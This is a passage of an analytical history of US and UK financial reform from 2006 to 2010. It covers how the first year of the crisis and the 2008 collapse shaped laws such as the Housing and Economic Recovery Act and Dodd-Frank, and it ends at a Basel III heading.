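Congress did tighten regulation of one area of finance, credit rating agencies, in a year without a financial crisis. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and many regulations relied on the grades of a few officially recognised agencies. The SEC had chosen those few by an informal process with no published standards, which protected the two largest, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, from competition. Both had rated Enron a safe investment until four days before its bankruptcy in December 2001.

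The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act, which President Bush signed in September 2006, set up a formal registration system for rating agencies, made them disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and let the SEC inspect them. It barred the SEC from regulating how agencies determine ratings. The bill passed the Senate without a recorded vote. Smaller agencies that wanted official recognition supported it, just as smaller banks had supported the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. By the time the law took effect in 2007, the agencies had given their top grade to many of the mortgage securities that failed soon afterward. Dodd-Frank later added liability, stricter inspections and a dedicated office at the SEC.

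The SEC also partly addressed the gap that GAO had described. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act had let investment banks volunteer for SEC supervision of the whole group, and GAO recorded that act as fulfilling its 1994 call to modernise financial regulation. In 2004 the SEC set up a broader voluntary programme, and the five largest independent investment banks joined. One reason to join was that the European Union was about to require foreign groups to have such a supervisor. The programme also let the banks use their own models to calculate required capital. Michel cites the SEC's inspector general, who found that Bear Stearns had complied with several of the programme's requirements but still collapsed.

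One recommendation to Congress from the LTCM report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets became law before the crisis. The Working Group wanted to make it easier for a firm to cancel its derivatives with a bankrupt partner, offset what each side owed the other, and settle the difference. Regulators thought this would keep one failure from causing others, and dealers liked it because it put them ahead of other creditors. The Working Group noted that the proposal was already before Congress when LTCM got into trouble. On 27 July 2000 the House Banking Committee approved both the derivatives bill and a version of this proposal. The hedge fund disclosure bill, which the industry did not want, was not on the agenda. Congress finally passed the cancellation proposal in 2005 as part of a bankruptcy law.

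## What the first year of the crisis changed

The thirteen months from August 2007 to Lehman's failure show how much reform a crisis could bring about without a collapse. House prices in ten large cities fell by 11% in a year, lending to people with poor credit almost stopped, and the Fed rescued an investment bank. By the end of July 2008, Congress had given Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a stronger regulator, and the Fed had issued national mortgage rules. But the Treasury's plan to reorganise financial regulation as a whole had not become a bill when Lehman failed.

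### Mortgage lending

On 15 November 2007 the House passed the Mortgage Reform and Anti-Predatory Lending Act by 291 votes to 127. Brad Miller, whose similar bill had failed in 2005, had introduced it less than four weeks earlier. According to Inman News' *House passes controversial anti-predatory lending bill* (2007), the bill would have made lenders check that borrowers had a reasonable ability to repay, created a national licensing system for people who arrange mortgages, and given firms that bundled mortgages for investors some legal liability. The Bush administration opposed many of its provisions. The Senate sent the bill to its Banking Committee on 3 December, the last major action listed in ProPublica's *H.R.3915*.

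ProPublica's *House Vote 1118* shows 227 Democrats and 64 Republicans in favour and only Republicans against. The Democrats could have passed the bill alone, so their 2006 election victory probably mattered at least as much as the crisis. Still, a third of the Republicans who voted supported it, two years after a Republican House had failed to vote on any such bill.

Two of the three main provisions were adopted by other routes within nine months. Congress put a licensing system into the housing act of July 2008. The Fed addressed the ability to repay in rules it proposed in December 2007 and adopted on 14 July 2008, using power Congress had given it in 1994. On loans with unusually high interest rates, lenders had to verify the borrower's income and could no longer lend on the value of the house alone. The rules also limited penalties for early repayment and made lenders collect money for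 property taxes and insurance along with the monthly payment.

The Fed did not need a collapse to adopt these rules, but by then subprime mortgages, the loans to people with poor credit, had almost disappeared, so lenders had much less reason to fight the rules. In a speech on 26 March 2008, reprinted in the Treasury Department's *Treasury Press Releases* (2008), Paulson said that the subprime market was "now largely closed." The Fed's rules did not take effect until October 2009. The House bill's third provision, on firms that bundled mortgages, would have affected Wall Street directly, and it did not pass in 2008. Congress returned to the subject in Dodd-Frank, whose chapter on mortgages has the same name as the 2007 bill.

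### The rescue of Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, the fifth-largest American investment bank, relied heavily on very short-term loans. In mid-March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them, and it ran out of cash within days. The Fed arranged for JPMorgan Chase to buy it and lent about $29 billion against mortgage assets that JPMorgan did not want. To keep the panic from spreading, the Fed also began lending to other large investment banks. 6abc's *Fed plans major overhaul* describes this as the biggest expansion of the Fed's credit authority since the 1930s.

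Commercial banks can borrow from the Fed in an emergency and accept strict supervision in return, but investment banks could now borrow without that supervision. Paulson argued that any regular access to Fed loans should come with the same kind of supervision, but thought it "premature" to conclude that the access should be permanent. In July the Fed and the SEC signed an agreement to share information about the investment banks.

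Congress passed no law on investment banks in response, just as it had not tightened the rules for hedge funds after the rescue of LTCM. Senior officials had considered asking for stronger powers in 1999 and decided against it, but now a Republican Treasury Secretary wanted the Fed to be able to examine any large financial firm.

### Paulson's Blueprint

The Treasury Department's *Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure* (2008) came out on 31 March, two weeks after the rescue, but the Treasury had started work on a reorganisation before the crisis. In March 2007 Paulson held a conference on the competitiveness of American capital markets. Wall Street leaders were then complaining that harsh regulation put them at a disadvantage to London and Asia, according to The Independent's *Paulson reveals plans for biggest financial reform since Depression*. The Treasury announced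 its review of the regulators that June and asked for public comments in October. The review was mainly meant to make regulation more efficient, not stricter.

The crisis influenced the short-term recommendations most. Lenders and brokers without federal supervision had made more than half of all subprime mortgages, so the Treasury proposed a federal commission to grade how well each state regulated such lenders and brokers. It also wanted to add three bank regulators to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets and to set clearer conditions for Fed loans to firms that were not banks. The medium-term recommendations, which mostly concerned older disputes, included merging the SEC with the CFTC, closing the Office of Thrift Supervision, and letting insurers choose a federal regulator instead of state regulators.

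The long-term plan was much more ambitious. Existing agencies each covered a type of firm or product, such as banks or futures. The Treasury wanted to replace most of them with three regulators that each had one purpose. One would limit risk-taking by firms with a government guarantee, such as banks with insured deposits. Another would protect the customers of every kind of financial firm. The Fed would become the "market stability regulator," responsible for the system as a whole.

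In that role the Fed could have collected information from banks, insurers and hedge funds, joined other agencies' inspections, and published figures on growing risks. It could have ordered firms to reduce a risk only if that risk threatened the stability of the whole system. In exchange, it would have given up its everyday supervision of bank holding companies. The Treasury expected the new powers to supplement market discipline, meaning the caution of investors who stand to lose their own money. It noted that regulators had previously called such discipline the most effective limit on systemic risk, citing the Working Group's report on LTCM among other documents.

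The Consumer Federation of America's *Response to the Department of the Treasury's Blueprint for a Modernized Financial* (2008) objected that the plan would let the Fed act only once the danger had arrived. It also argued that the crisis came from regulators' unwillingness to use the powers they already had, which a new structure would not fix. The history of the Fed's mortgage rules supports that argument. The group compared the plan to telling people stranded on their rooftops by Hurricane Katrina that the government would restructure its emergency services in a few years.

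The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Preliminary Observations on the U.S. Treasury Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory* reported that most observers thought major legislation unlikely before the November election. Paulson wanted most of the plan to wait until "after the present market difficulties are past." In the Risk.net article *Paulson regulatory shakeup looks unlikely*, the former bank regulator Jeff Rendel predicted that the proposals to combine agencies would be "quietly dropped."

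Leading Democrats thought the plan was too weak. Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said it would do little about the current crisis. Barney Frank, his counterpart in the House, thought it gave the Fed too little power for its wider role. In *Pelosi Statement on Paulson Proposal to Overhaul Regulation of the Financial Markets* (2008), House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it a step in the right direction but wanted to go further. Coffee's theory that the industry defeats reform in quiet times does not explain this outcome very well, because Paulson was in no hurry and the people who controlled the committees wanted a different plan.

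### What the 2009 plan added

The Obama administration published its plan on 17 June 2009, and it became the starting point for Dodd-Frank. McDonald, in *Comparing the Paulson Blueprint with the Geithner White Paper*, set the two documents side by side for the Pew Charitable Trusts. The main comparisons are these:

| Subject | Paulson's Blueprint, March 2008 | Obama plan, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|
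| Consumer protection | One agency for all financial products, with power to override state laws | One agency for credit, savings and payments, with stricter state laws left in place |
| Risks to the whole system | Fed monitors risks but stops supervising individual firms | Fed supervises the largest and most connected firms under stricter rules |
| Coordination | A larger President's Working Group, as an interim step | A permanent council of regulators |
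| Failing firms that are not banks | Generally bankruptcy | A government takeover procedure modelled on the one for banks |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | Fed can demand information and order corrections | Standard contracts go through clearing houses |
| Hedge funds | Must register | Must register |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Merge into the regulator of national banks | Merge into the regulator of national banks |
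| SEC and CFTC | Merge | Keep separate |
| Money market funds, securitisation and executive pay | No specific proposals | Stricter rules |

Of the 14 items in McDonald's summary table, seven appear in both plans, four only in the Obama plan and three only in the Blueprint. That count overstates the overlap because it leaves out derivatives, securitisation, executive pay and money market funds. McDonald also had help from former members of Paulson's team. Frank said in August 2009 that Paulson had "outlined much of what we plan to do," but he was trying to pass the bill and had reason to present it as bipartisan.

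The shared proposals mostly concern which agency does what, while the new ones mostly restrict what firms may do or prepare for their failure. Even the shared proposals could have different purposes. Cunningham and Zaring, in *The Three or Four Approaches to Financial Regulation*, compare the Blueprint with two reports from a group led by Paul Volcker, which they treat as its Democratic counterpart. Both proposed centralising regulation. But the Blueprint was meant to help American firms compete abroad and left much of the work to industry self-regulation, while Volcker's group wanted closer control of firms, including limits on their size.

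Several of the additions, including the takeover procedure, the clearing of derivatives and the money market rules, match the events of September 2008. But the idea of a takeover procedure came before the collapse. Paulson and Bernanke had raised it with a congressman after Bear Stearns, and Paulson called for it publicly in London in early July, in his *Remarks on the U.S., the World Economy and Markets before the Chatham House*. He argued that bankruptcy could be too disruptive for a large financial firm in a crisis, and that existing emergency procedures covered only banks. He wanted regulators to be able to manage such a failure, with losses for shareholders and creditors and a very high threshold for using the power, such as a bankruptcy filing.

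Before the 2008 collapse, the 2007–09 crisis had already put one of Dodd-Frank's most important provisions on the Treasury's agenda, but Congress had not yet taken it up.

### A new regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The Housing and Economic Recovery Act was the main regulatory law of this period. The Senate passed it by 72 votes to 13 on 26 July 2008, according to Voteview's *110th Congress > Senate > Vote 628* (2008). The House had approved it 272 to 152 earlier that week, and President Bush signed it on 30 July. The act replaced the weak regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had more control over their capital and could close them if they failed. It also let the Treasury lend to the companies or invest in them until the end of 2009, on whatever terms the Secretary thought appropriate, according to the Congressional Research Service's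 *Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008*.

The reform had nearly passed in 2005, and Congress had taken it up again before the crisis. In May 2007 the new Democratic House passed a similar bill by about three to one. The remaining obstacle was the Senate's old dispute over shrinking the companies' mortgage portfolios.

Mortgage losses made that dispute harder to sustain. As private investors withdrew, the two companies' share of new mortgages rose from 46% in the second quarter of 2007 to 76% in the fourth, according to Paulson's March speech. The administration could hardly insist on shrinking them when so much of the market depended on them. Democrats who wanted to protect the supply of home loans had more reason to want the companies properly capitalised. In March, Paulson said the reform was well on its way to "the finish line." In May, the Senate Banking Committee, which had split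 along party lines in 2005, approved a version by 19 votes to 2.

In July, investors began to doubt that the companies would survive. Paulson asked for the power to support them with public money, and Congress included it in the bill that created the new regulator and helped struggling homeowners. That combination made the bill hard to oppose just before an election. The Los Angeles Times article *Congress tosses a life preserver to housing market* attributes the bill's large majority in the Senate to "election-year jitters" about the economy.

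This is good evidence that a crisis short of collapse can complete a strict reform. But both parties already supported the proposal in principle, and the companies it restricted were about to need public money. Few other reforms had both advantages. The act also came too late to prevent the companies' failure. On the day Bush signed it, *Statement of Director James B. Lockhart, III on the Creation of FHFA* (Lockhart 2008) said that the new agency had "all the authorities necessary" to oversee them. Less than six weeks later, Lockhart used those authorities to take control of both companies.

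### Britain after Northern Rock

Britain had a banking crisis of its own in September 2007. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, depended on selling bundled loans to investors, and that market had frozen in August. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next morning depositors queued to withdraw their savings. They had good reason to, since deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000. The government ended the run by guaranteeing the deposits and nationalised the bank in February 2008 after failing to find an acceptable buyer.

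The UK Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority shared responsibility for financial stability, and none of them was clearly in charge of the response to the run on Northern Rock. Six months after the run, Paulson's Blueprint still noted that many people credited this arrangement with making the British economy more competitive.

In February 2008, Parliament took three days to pass a temporary law that let the government take over failing banks for a year. By July ministers were proposing permanent changes. The Bank of England would have a legal duty to protect financial stability and a new committee to oversee that work, and regulators would have a special procedure for failing banks. Parliament enacted these changes in the Banking Act of February 2009.

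The Banking Act 2009 passed after Lehman failed, so its passage doesn't clearly show the effect of Northern Rock's failure. But the government had settled on the main proposals before Lehman failed, and its temporary powers were about to expire. Britain would very probably have adopted a procedure for failing banks even without the 2008 collapse.

The wider reorganisation took longer. Labour had created the Financial Services Authority and did not want to abolish it, but the coalition that replaced it in government in 2010 proposed doing so. A British government with a parliamentary majority can usually pass its own bills, so American obstacles such as the filibuster cannot fully explain why broad reform did not follow the first year of the crisis. In both countries, lawmakers mainly dealt with the institutions visibly in trouble, which were mortgage companies in the United States and deposit-taking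 banks in Britain.

### Whether thirteen months was long enough

Dodd-Frank became law 13 months after the Obama plan, when Democrats held the presidency and large majorities in Congress. The Blueprint came out less than six months before Lehman failed, in an election year, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. It had almost no chance of becoming law in that time, so its failure is weak evidence of what a crisis of the same size might have produced by 2010.

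There are signs that reform would have stayed on the agenda. In April 2008 Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, wrote in the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Response to the Treasury Department's Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure* that congressional leaders and presidential candidates were already willing to accept fundamental reform. Paulson had also become less patient. In London he still called the Blueprint a long-term plan but saw "a unique opportunity to accelerate this process," and on 10 July he testified to Congress about it.

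However, a general willingness to reform does not guarantee a majority for a particular bill. Republicans and Democrats disagreed about whether a federal consumer agency should override state laws, and the Fed was likely to resist losing its supervision of banks. Paulson's original timetable would also have put the decision after markets recovered. After LTCM, Congress had lost interest in regulating hedge funds once markets recovered.

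The next president would probably still have faced some pressure to act, because the economy was in recession and mortgage losses were growing. The evidence from July 2008 suggests that the most likely results would have been stricter mortgage laws and some supervision of the investment banks that borrowed from the Fed. A procedure for winding down those banks was also possible, since the Treasury already wanted one. Compulsory clearing of derivatives seems less likely, because officials were already trying to make that market safer through voluntary work with the dealers, and Paulson did not ask Congress to require clearing.

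## How the 2008 collapse became the Dodd-Frank Act

President Obama signed Dodd-Frank on 21 July 2010. The 2008 collapse contributed to the act in two main ways. It made voters angry at the banks, and it helped the Democrats win the large majorities that passed the bill. Even so, the bill got no more than the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, and several proposals that the collapse had made popular failed.

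### The bailout and the election

On 29 September 2008, five weeks before an election, the House rejected the $700 billion bailout by 228 to 205. More than two-thirds of Republicans and 40% of Democrats opposed it, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). The Dow Jones index fell by 7% that day. The Senate then added higher deposit insurance and tax breaks, and the House passed the new version on 3 October by 263 to 171. ProPublica's *House Vote 681* shows that House Republicans still opposed it by 108 to 91, although a Republican president had urged them to pass it during the panic.

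The bailout later helped the reformers. Few voters followed arguments about derivatives or bank capital, but everyone understood that the government had given money to banks. The bailout law also gave Elizabeth Warren a platform. It created the Congressional Oversight Panel to watch how the Treasury spent the money, and Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, appointed Warren to it in November. She became its chair and often criticised the Treasury on television. In January 2009 the panel recommended a consumer regulator much like the one she had proposed in 2007.

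In the November election, the Democrats won the presidency and gained eight Senate seats. They believed that voters wanted financial reform, but the new administration ranked it behind the economic stimulus and health care, according to *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (Woolley and Ziegler 2011), the most detailed of the early studies of how the act came about. The public's priorities were similar. Financial reform consistently got less news coverage and fewer Google searches than health care, and *Time* magazine left Dodd-Frank out of its graphic of the main events of 2010.

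### The votes

Barney Frank's committee held hearings on the Treasury's plan through the autumn of 2009, and the House passed its bill in December. The Senate Banking Committee, under Chris Dodd, approved its own version in March 2010. In June, negotiators from both chambers merged the bills into one, which each chamber then had to pass.

| Date | Vote | Result | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
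| 11 December 2009 | House passes its bill | 223–202 | 0 |
| 20 May 2010 | Senate passes its bill | 59–39 | 4 |
| 30 June 2010 | House passes the merged bill | 237–192 | 3 |
| 15 July 2010 | Senate ends debate on the merged bill | 60–38 | 3 |
| 15 July 2010 | Senate passes the merged bill | 60–39 | 3 |

The margins were smaller than the Democrats' majorities suggest. ProPublica's *House Vote 968* records that 27 Democrats voted against the House bill in December. It would have failed if 11 more had joined them. Many of the doubters belonged to the New Democrat Coalition, a group of 68 moderates with close ties to the financial industry.

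Senate Democrats needed 60 votes to end a filibuster. They briefly held 60 seats in 2009, but by July 2010 they had 58, including two independents, and Russ Feingold of Wisconsin refused to support the bill because he thought it too weak. The sponsors therefore needed all three of the Republicans who voted with them. PBS's *Financial Reform Moves Toward a Final Senate Vote* names them as Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine and Scott Brown of Massachusetts. Any one of the three could have demanded changes, as Brown did.

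### Why the Volcker rule came late

Paul Volcker wanted to stop banks from speculating with their own money while the government insured their deposits. A private group he chaired recommended limits on such trading in January 2009. Obama had made Volcker an adviser but ignored the idea for most of the year. The June plan gave it little space, and Columbia Journalism Review complained that the plan did not separate banking from speculative trading. The House bill only allowed the Fed to restrict such trading.

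The administration changed its mind because of bankers' bonuses. In October 2009, a year after the rescue, Goldman Sachs and other investment banks announced large executive bonuses. White House polling then found that the public thought Obama was too close to Wall Street. He complained about "fat-cat bankers" in a television interview in December, and by the end of the month he had decided to back Volcker, overruling Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and Larry Summers, his chief economic adviser. He announced the Volcker rule on 21 January 2010, and shares in the big banks fell sharply.

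Two days earlier, Scott Brown had unexpectedly won the Massachusetts special election for the seat of Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat who had died in August. Columbia Journalism Review asked whether Obama's announcement was a quick reaction to the Democrats' defeat. Dodd told Volcker at a hearing that most people saw it that way. Volcker replied that the president had decided long before the election, and Dodd conceded the point. The defeat may have affected how hard Obama pressed the idea, but it does not explain why he adopted it.

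Brown's victory clearly weakened the Volcker Rule. It left the Democrats one vote short of the 60 they needed. To win Brown's support, the conference let banks put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. Fortune's *Sheriff Volcker leaves Wall Street untamed* (2011) blamed the administration for standing aside while Congress weakened the rule.

Between January and June, however, the Volcker rule had become stricter. Senators were unenthusiastic at first, and by late February newspapers were reporting that the administration was backing away from it. On 16 April, the SEC sued Goldman Sachs for fraud. It alleged that in 2007 Goldman had sold investors a mortgage-linked investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Within weeks, the Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin proposed a tougher version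 of the rule that wrote the ban into law instead of leaving it to regulators, and covered whole banking groups, not just their insured banks. Much of their version survived in the final act.

Woolley and Ziegler think the SEC's suit greatly helped the whole bill. The timing fits their view, since Senate Republicans blocked debate for three days at the end of April, after the SEC sued, and then gave way. But Dodd's committee had approved the bill before the suit, so the suit probably did more to make the bill stricter than to get it a vote.

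The timing of the SEC's suit against Goldman was partly luck, since the SEC could have filed it six months later. But the suit's political effect depended on the collapse. If the government had not rescued the banks, most voters would probably have seen the suit as a dispute between Goldman and some professional investors who had lost money. On 15 July, the day of the Senate's final vote, Goldman agreed to pay $550 million to settle.

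### Why the derivatives terms became stricter

Unlike the Volcker rule, compulsory clearing of derivatives was in the administration's plans from the start. Geithner described it in a letter to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi in May 2009, a month before the full plan. The proposal largely reversed a 2000 law that had exempted most swaps from CFTC regulation. AIG's failure had changed expert opinion. Officials had believed that derivatives moved risk to the firms best able to bear it, but the Treasury now argued that they had spread the crisis. Gary Gensler, who had supported the 2000 law as a Treasury official, became chairman of the CFTC and one of the strongest advocates of regulation.

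Resistance also came from companies outside finance. Manufacturers such as Caterpillar and Boeing use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in prices, interest rates and exchange rates, and they objected before any committee took up the plan. Of the 788 organisations that registered to lobby on Dodd-Frank, almost two-thirds were from outside finance. The New Democrats got the House committee to exempt companies that use derivatives to manage ordinary business risks. Gensler warned that banks could use this exemption to hide much of their own trading.

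The strictest proposal came, unexpectedly, from Blanche Lincoln, a moderate Democrat from Arkansas who chaired the Senate Agriculture Committee. The committee oversees the CFTC because futures began with farm products. Lincoln had angered her party's left by opposing a public health insurance plan and a bill to help unions organise, so the unions backed a challenger in her primary. In the spring of 2010 she proposed that banks move all their derivatives trading into separate companies with their own capital and no federal guarantees. This went further than the Treasury's plan or the House bill.

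Finance lobbyists expected the conference to drop the idea. Lincoln won her primary two days before the conference opened, but she refused to give it up. She eventually agreed to let banks keep trading interest rate and currency swaps themselves, while most other kinds had to move out of the banks. Woolley and Ziegler consider the result far stronger than what regulators would otherwise have got. Their assessment seems generous, because interest rate and currency swaps made up most of the market.

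Lincoln's primary in Arkansas had no direct connection with Lehman's failure, and without the primary the act would probably have required clearing but left out her provision. Yet she could have tried to win back liberal voters on many subjects, and she chose banks in a year when attacking them was especially popular.

### How the consumer bureau survived

The consumer bureau started with less support than clearing did. Geithner did not mention consumers when he testified about reform in March 2009, and the administration was still undecided in late May. Dodd recalled that a bipartisan group of legislators looked at him as if he were crazy when he told them the bill should be based on consumer protection. After the agency appeared in the June plan, a lobbyist for the Financial Services Roundtable, which represents large firms, told *American Banker* that "our goal is to kill it."

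*Dodd-Frank*, the Sheffield paper, traces the agency's survival to a split between large and small banks. At hearings in July 2009, the associations for both opposed the agency, but the small banks also insisted that a few huge firms, not they, had caused the crisis. Frank used this resentment in a speech that month, promising that the agency would respect community banks and warning them not to let their "big, big brothers" hide behind them.

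Congress later agreed that banks with $10 billion or less in assets would have to follow the bureau's rules, but that their existing regulators would enforce them. According to the paper, small banks then dropped their opposition, which left the large banks fighting a popular proposal at a very bad time for them. Much of the evidence for this comes from Frank, who made the deal and had reason to think it decisive. But the general point is convincing, because small banks have customers and directors in every congressional district. Car dealers do too, and they won a full exemption for the loans they arrange.

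Woolley and Ziegler give more credit to organised support for the agency. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that grew to more than 250 consumer groups and unions, started in June 2009 with a budget of about $1.5 million a year. Woolley and Ziegler call it the first cohesive voice from outside the industry in American financial politics, and they doubt that the agency or the Volcker rule would have survived without it. In December 2009 the coalition helped defeat an amendment by Walt Minnick, an Idaho Democrat, that would have removed the agency from the House bill.

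These explanations are compatible. The concessions left fewer determined opponents, and the coalition made it harder for Democrats to trade away what remained. But the concessions did weaken the proposals, including by dropping the Treasury's plan to require lenders to offer simple, standardised loans alongside their other products.

One compromise made the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stronger. Bob Corker, a Republican senator from Tennessee, suggested putting it inside the Fed under a single director, instead of creating a separate commission with members from both parties. Corker and nearly all other Republicans then voted against the bill, but the design stayed. It gave the bureau a share of the Fed's income, so the bureau did not have to ask Congress for money each year. It also gave the Fed no say over the bureau's decisions.

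The collapse also made the large banks unwelcome allies. Frank said they had lost most of their political influence in the crash, while the small banks had kept theirs.

### What failed despite the collapse

| Proposal | Outcome | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Let bankruptcy judges reduce mortgage debts | Senate rejected it 45–51 in April 2009 | Republicans, 12 Democrats, lenders of all sizes |
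| Cap the size of banks | Senate rejected it 33–61 in May 2010 | Most Republicans, 27 Democrats, the Treasury |
| Wind down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Senate rejected it 43–56 in May 2010 | Almost all Democrats, housing and banking groups |
| Merge the bank regulators | Dodd's committee dropped it by March 2010 | Regulators and much of the industry |
| Merge the SEC and the CFTC | Not in the administration's plan | Congressional committees |

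Bankruptcy judges could already reduce what a person owed on a car or a second home, but not on a main home. Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, wanted to remove that exception so that fewer families would lose their homes. The House passed the change by 234 to 191 in March 2009. According to Roll Call's *Senate Defeats Mortgage Cram Down* (2009), Durbin spent more than a year negotiating with banks, but the Senate rejected the change. Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, argued that mortgages were cheap partly because lenders knew that no judge could rewrite them.

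In a radio interview quoted in The American Prospect's *Cramdown's Downfall*, Durbin concluded that the banks "frankly own the place." Frank disagreed and said that community banks and credit unions had beaten him.

That same day, the House passed a bill against abusive credit card practices by about five to one, and it became law within weeks. American Banker's *Senate Rejects Cram-Down, House OKs Credit Card Reform* reports that the White House lobbied hard for the credit card bill but did little for Durbin's amendment. A few large banks also issued most credit cards, while small lenders all over the country made mortgages. Both measures went before the same Congress seven months after the collapse, so the collapse cannot explain why only one passed.

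Democratic senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman proposed the amendment to cap bank size. It would have barred any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's insured deposits and limited each bank's other borrowing. Huffington Post (2010) reported that 30 Democrats and three conservative Republicans voted for it, while Dodd voted against. The idea was apparently popular, since nine of the 13 Democratic incumbents facing re-election supported it, according to The American Prospect.

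The Treasury did not support the cap. Kwak (2010), in *Wall Street CEOs Are Nuts*, quotes a senior Treasury official who told *New York* magazine that the amendment "probably would have happened" if the administration had wanted it. That claim was optimistic but not absurd, because the amendment would have had exactly 60 votes if all 27 Democrats who voted no had switched.

John McCain, the 2008 Republican presidential candidate, proposed an amendment to set a date for ending government control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and then wind the companies down. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 140* shows that all 41 Republicans and two Democrats voted for it. According to the Congressional Record (2010), McCain pointed out that the companies had already cost taxpayers $145 billion, and Dodd called the amendment reckless. The administration and Democratic leaders wanted to put off the question until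 2011.

The crisis helps explain the result, along with party loyalty and lobbying. The housing market still depended on the two companies, so the collapse made reforming them more dangerous even as it made the case for reform much clearer.

Most of the separate regulatory agencies survived. Dodd's first draft, in November 2009, would have taken bank supervision away from the Fed as part of a thorough reorganisation. Other regulators fought over their powers, and most banks preferred to keep the supervisors they knew. By March 2010 Dodd had accepted the House's approach, a council made up of the existing agencies. Merging the SEC and the CFTC would have meant taking oversight of the CFTC away from the agriculture committees. Congress closed only the Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's old supervisor. Public anger did little to advance these mergers because few voters cared which agency inspected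 which bank.

### Two-tiered politics

Woolley and Ziegler attribute this mixed record to what they call two-tiered politics. Leaders of both parties wanted to stay on good terms with the financial elite, whose help they needed to manage the crisis and whose donations and expertise they valued. They also had to answer to angry voters and activists, including unions and consumer groups on the left and the Tea Party on the right. Obama pleased the financial elite by keeping most of the Bush administration's rescue measures and proposing few changes to the structure of regulation, while his promotion of Warren and Volcker pleased the voters and activists.

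On this account, experts settled the rules on systemic risk with little public involvement. The collapse affected these rules by changing specialists' minds, as it had changed Greenspan's, and that required little public attention. In September 2008 officials tried to arrange a private rescue of Lehman like the one for LTCM. When that failed, they could no longer rely on such arrangements, and the industry could not plausibly claim that market discipline was enough. Several trade associations even supported a council to watch for risks, partly because they expected it to bring less regulated competitors under similar rules.

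Public pressure mattered more for the consumer bureau, the Volcker rule and the strictest derivatives terms. Their outcome depended heavily on events such as the Massachusetts election and Lincoln's primary. Anger about the collapse also had to be renewed. By late 2009 bank bonuses were keeping it alive, and in January 2010 the official commission on the causes of the crisis held televised hearings at which several bank chiefs seemed unrepentant.

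Two-tiered politics describes what happened better than it predicts it. Voters were also angry about foreclosures and the size of the banks, yet the mortgage proposal and the cap on bank size both failed. By the time Congress made its decisions, the White House firmly supported the consumer bureau and the Volcker rule, but it gave the mortgage proposal little support and the cap none. Lincoln's provision is an exception, since it succeeded mainly because a committee chair refused to drop it.

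Pressure from voters produced near-unanimity only when senators risked little by their vote. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 130* (2010) shows the Senate agreeing by 96 to 1 that taxpayers should never again have to bail out the financial sector. Senators still disagreed about the bill itself.

### The collapse without the majority, and the majority without the collapse

The Democrats would probably have done well in 2008 even if Lehman had survived. They had controlled Congress since the 2006 elections, President Bush was very unpopular, the economy was already in recession, and the Republicans were defending 23 of the 35 Senate seats at stake. Woolley and Ziegler call the crisis a significant issue in the election but do not estimate how many votes it changed.

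Even a small effect could have mattered in the Senate. Al Franken won Minnesota by 312 votes. Mark Begich won Alaska by fewer than 4,000, a week after a jury convicted the Republican incumbent of failing to report gifts. Merkley, who later helped strengthen the Volcker rule, won Oregon by about three percentage points. Without those three seats, the Democrats would have needed six Republican votes in July 2010 instead of three. The crisis also helped them briefly reach 60 seats. Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania left the Republican Party in April 2009, after his vote for Obama's stimulus turned many Republicans against him.

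If the Democrats had won the same majorities without a collapse, they would probably have passed a smaller law. In a speech in New York in March 2008, Obama had already called for supervision of any firm that could borrow from the Fed, stronger capital and liquidity requirements, simpler regulatory structures and a commission to watch for risks to the whole system. Mortgage standards and supervision of investment banks already looked likely in mid-2008. Registration of hedge fund advisers was also realistic, and a weaker consumer agency was possible.

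The other reforms would have been harder to pass without the crisis. Even a year after the worst panic since the Depression, the House bill of December 2009 passed by only 21 votes, so moderate Democrats would have had considerable power over any bill in calmer conditions. Supporters of compulsory clearing could not have pointed to AIG as an example. The Volcker rule came out of anger at bailouts and bonuses and would almost certainly not have passed.

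If the collapse had happened but the Democrats had not won such large majorities, some reform would still have been likely, because almost every senator wanted to avoid future bailouts and regulators of both parties had changed their minds about derivatives. Republicans might have insisted on winding down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and on putting failing firms through bankruptcy instead of a government takeover, and an independent consumer bureau would have had little chance. In May 2010, Republicans complained that the Senate had rejected their amendments on the two mortgage companies and on a narrower approach to consumer protection, according to The Washington Times (2010).

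However, Republicans' votes in 2009 and 2010 only partly indicate how they would have acted in power. No House Republican voted for the reform bill in December 2009, but 91 had voted for the bailout when their own president asked for it. A President McCain would have had to respond to the collapse, and he would probably have had to negotiate with a Democratic Congress. The result could have been a broad law with different provisions. It is hard to separate the effects of crises and Democratic control of the House in Romano's history of banking laws, since the two so often coincided.

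The two routes also worked against each other. The bailouts angered conservatives as well as liberals, and that anger helped the Tea Party grow. In November 2010, less than four months after Obama signed Dodd-Frank, the Republicans won the House. If the bill had been delayed until 2011, the Democrats would have had to drop the consumer bureau, and probably many other provisions, to pass it.

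## Basel III and the designation of systemically important firms

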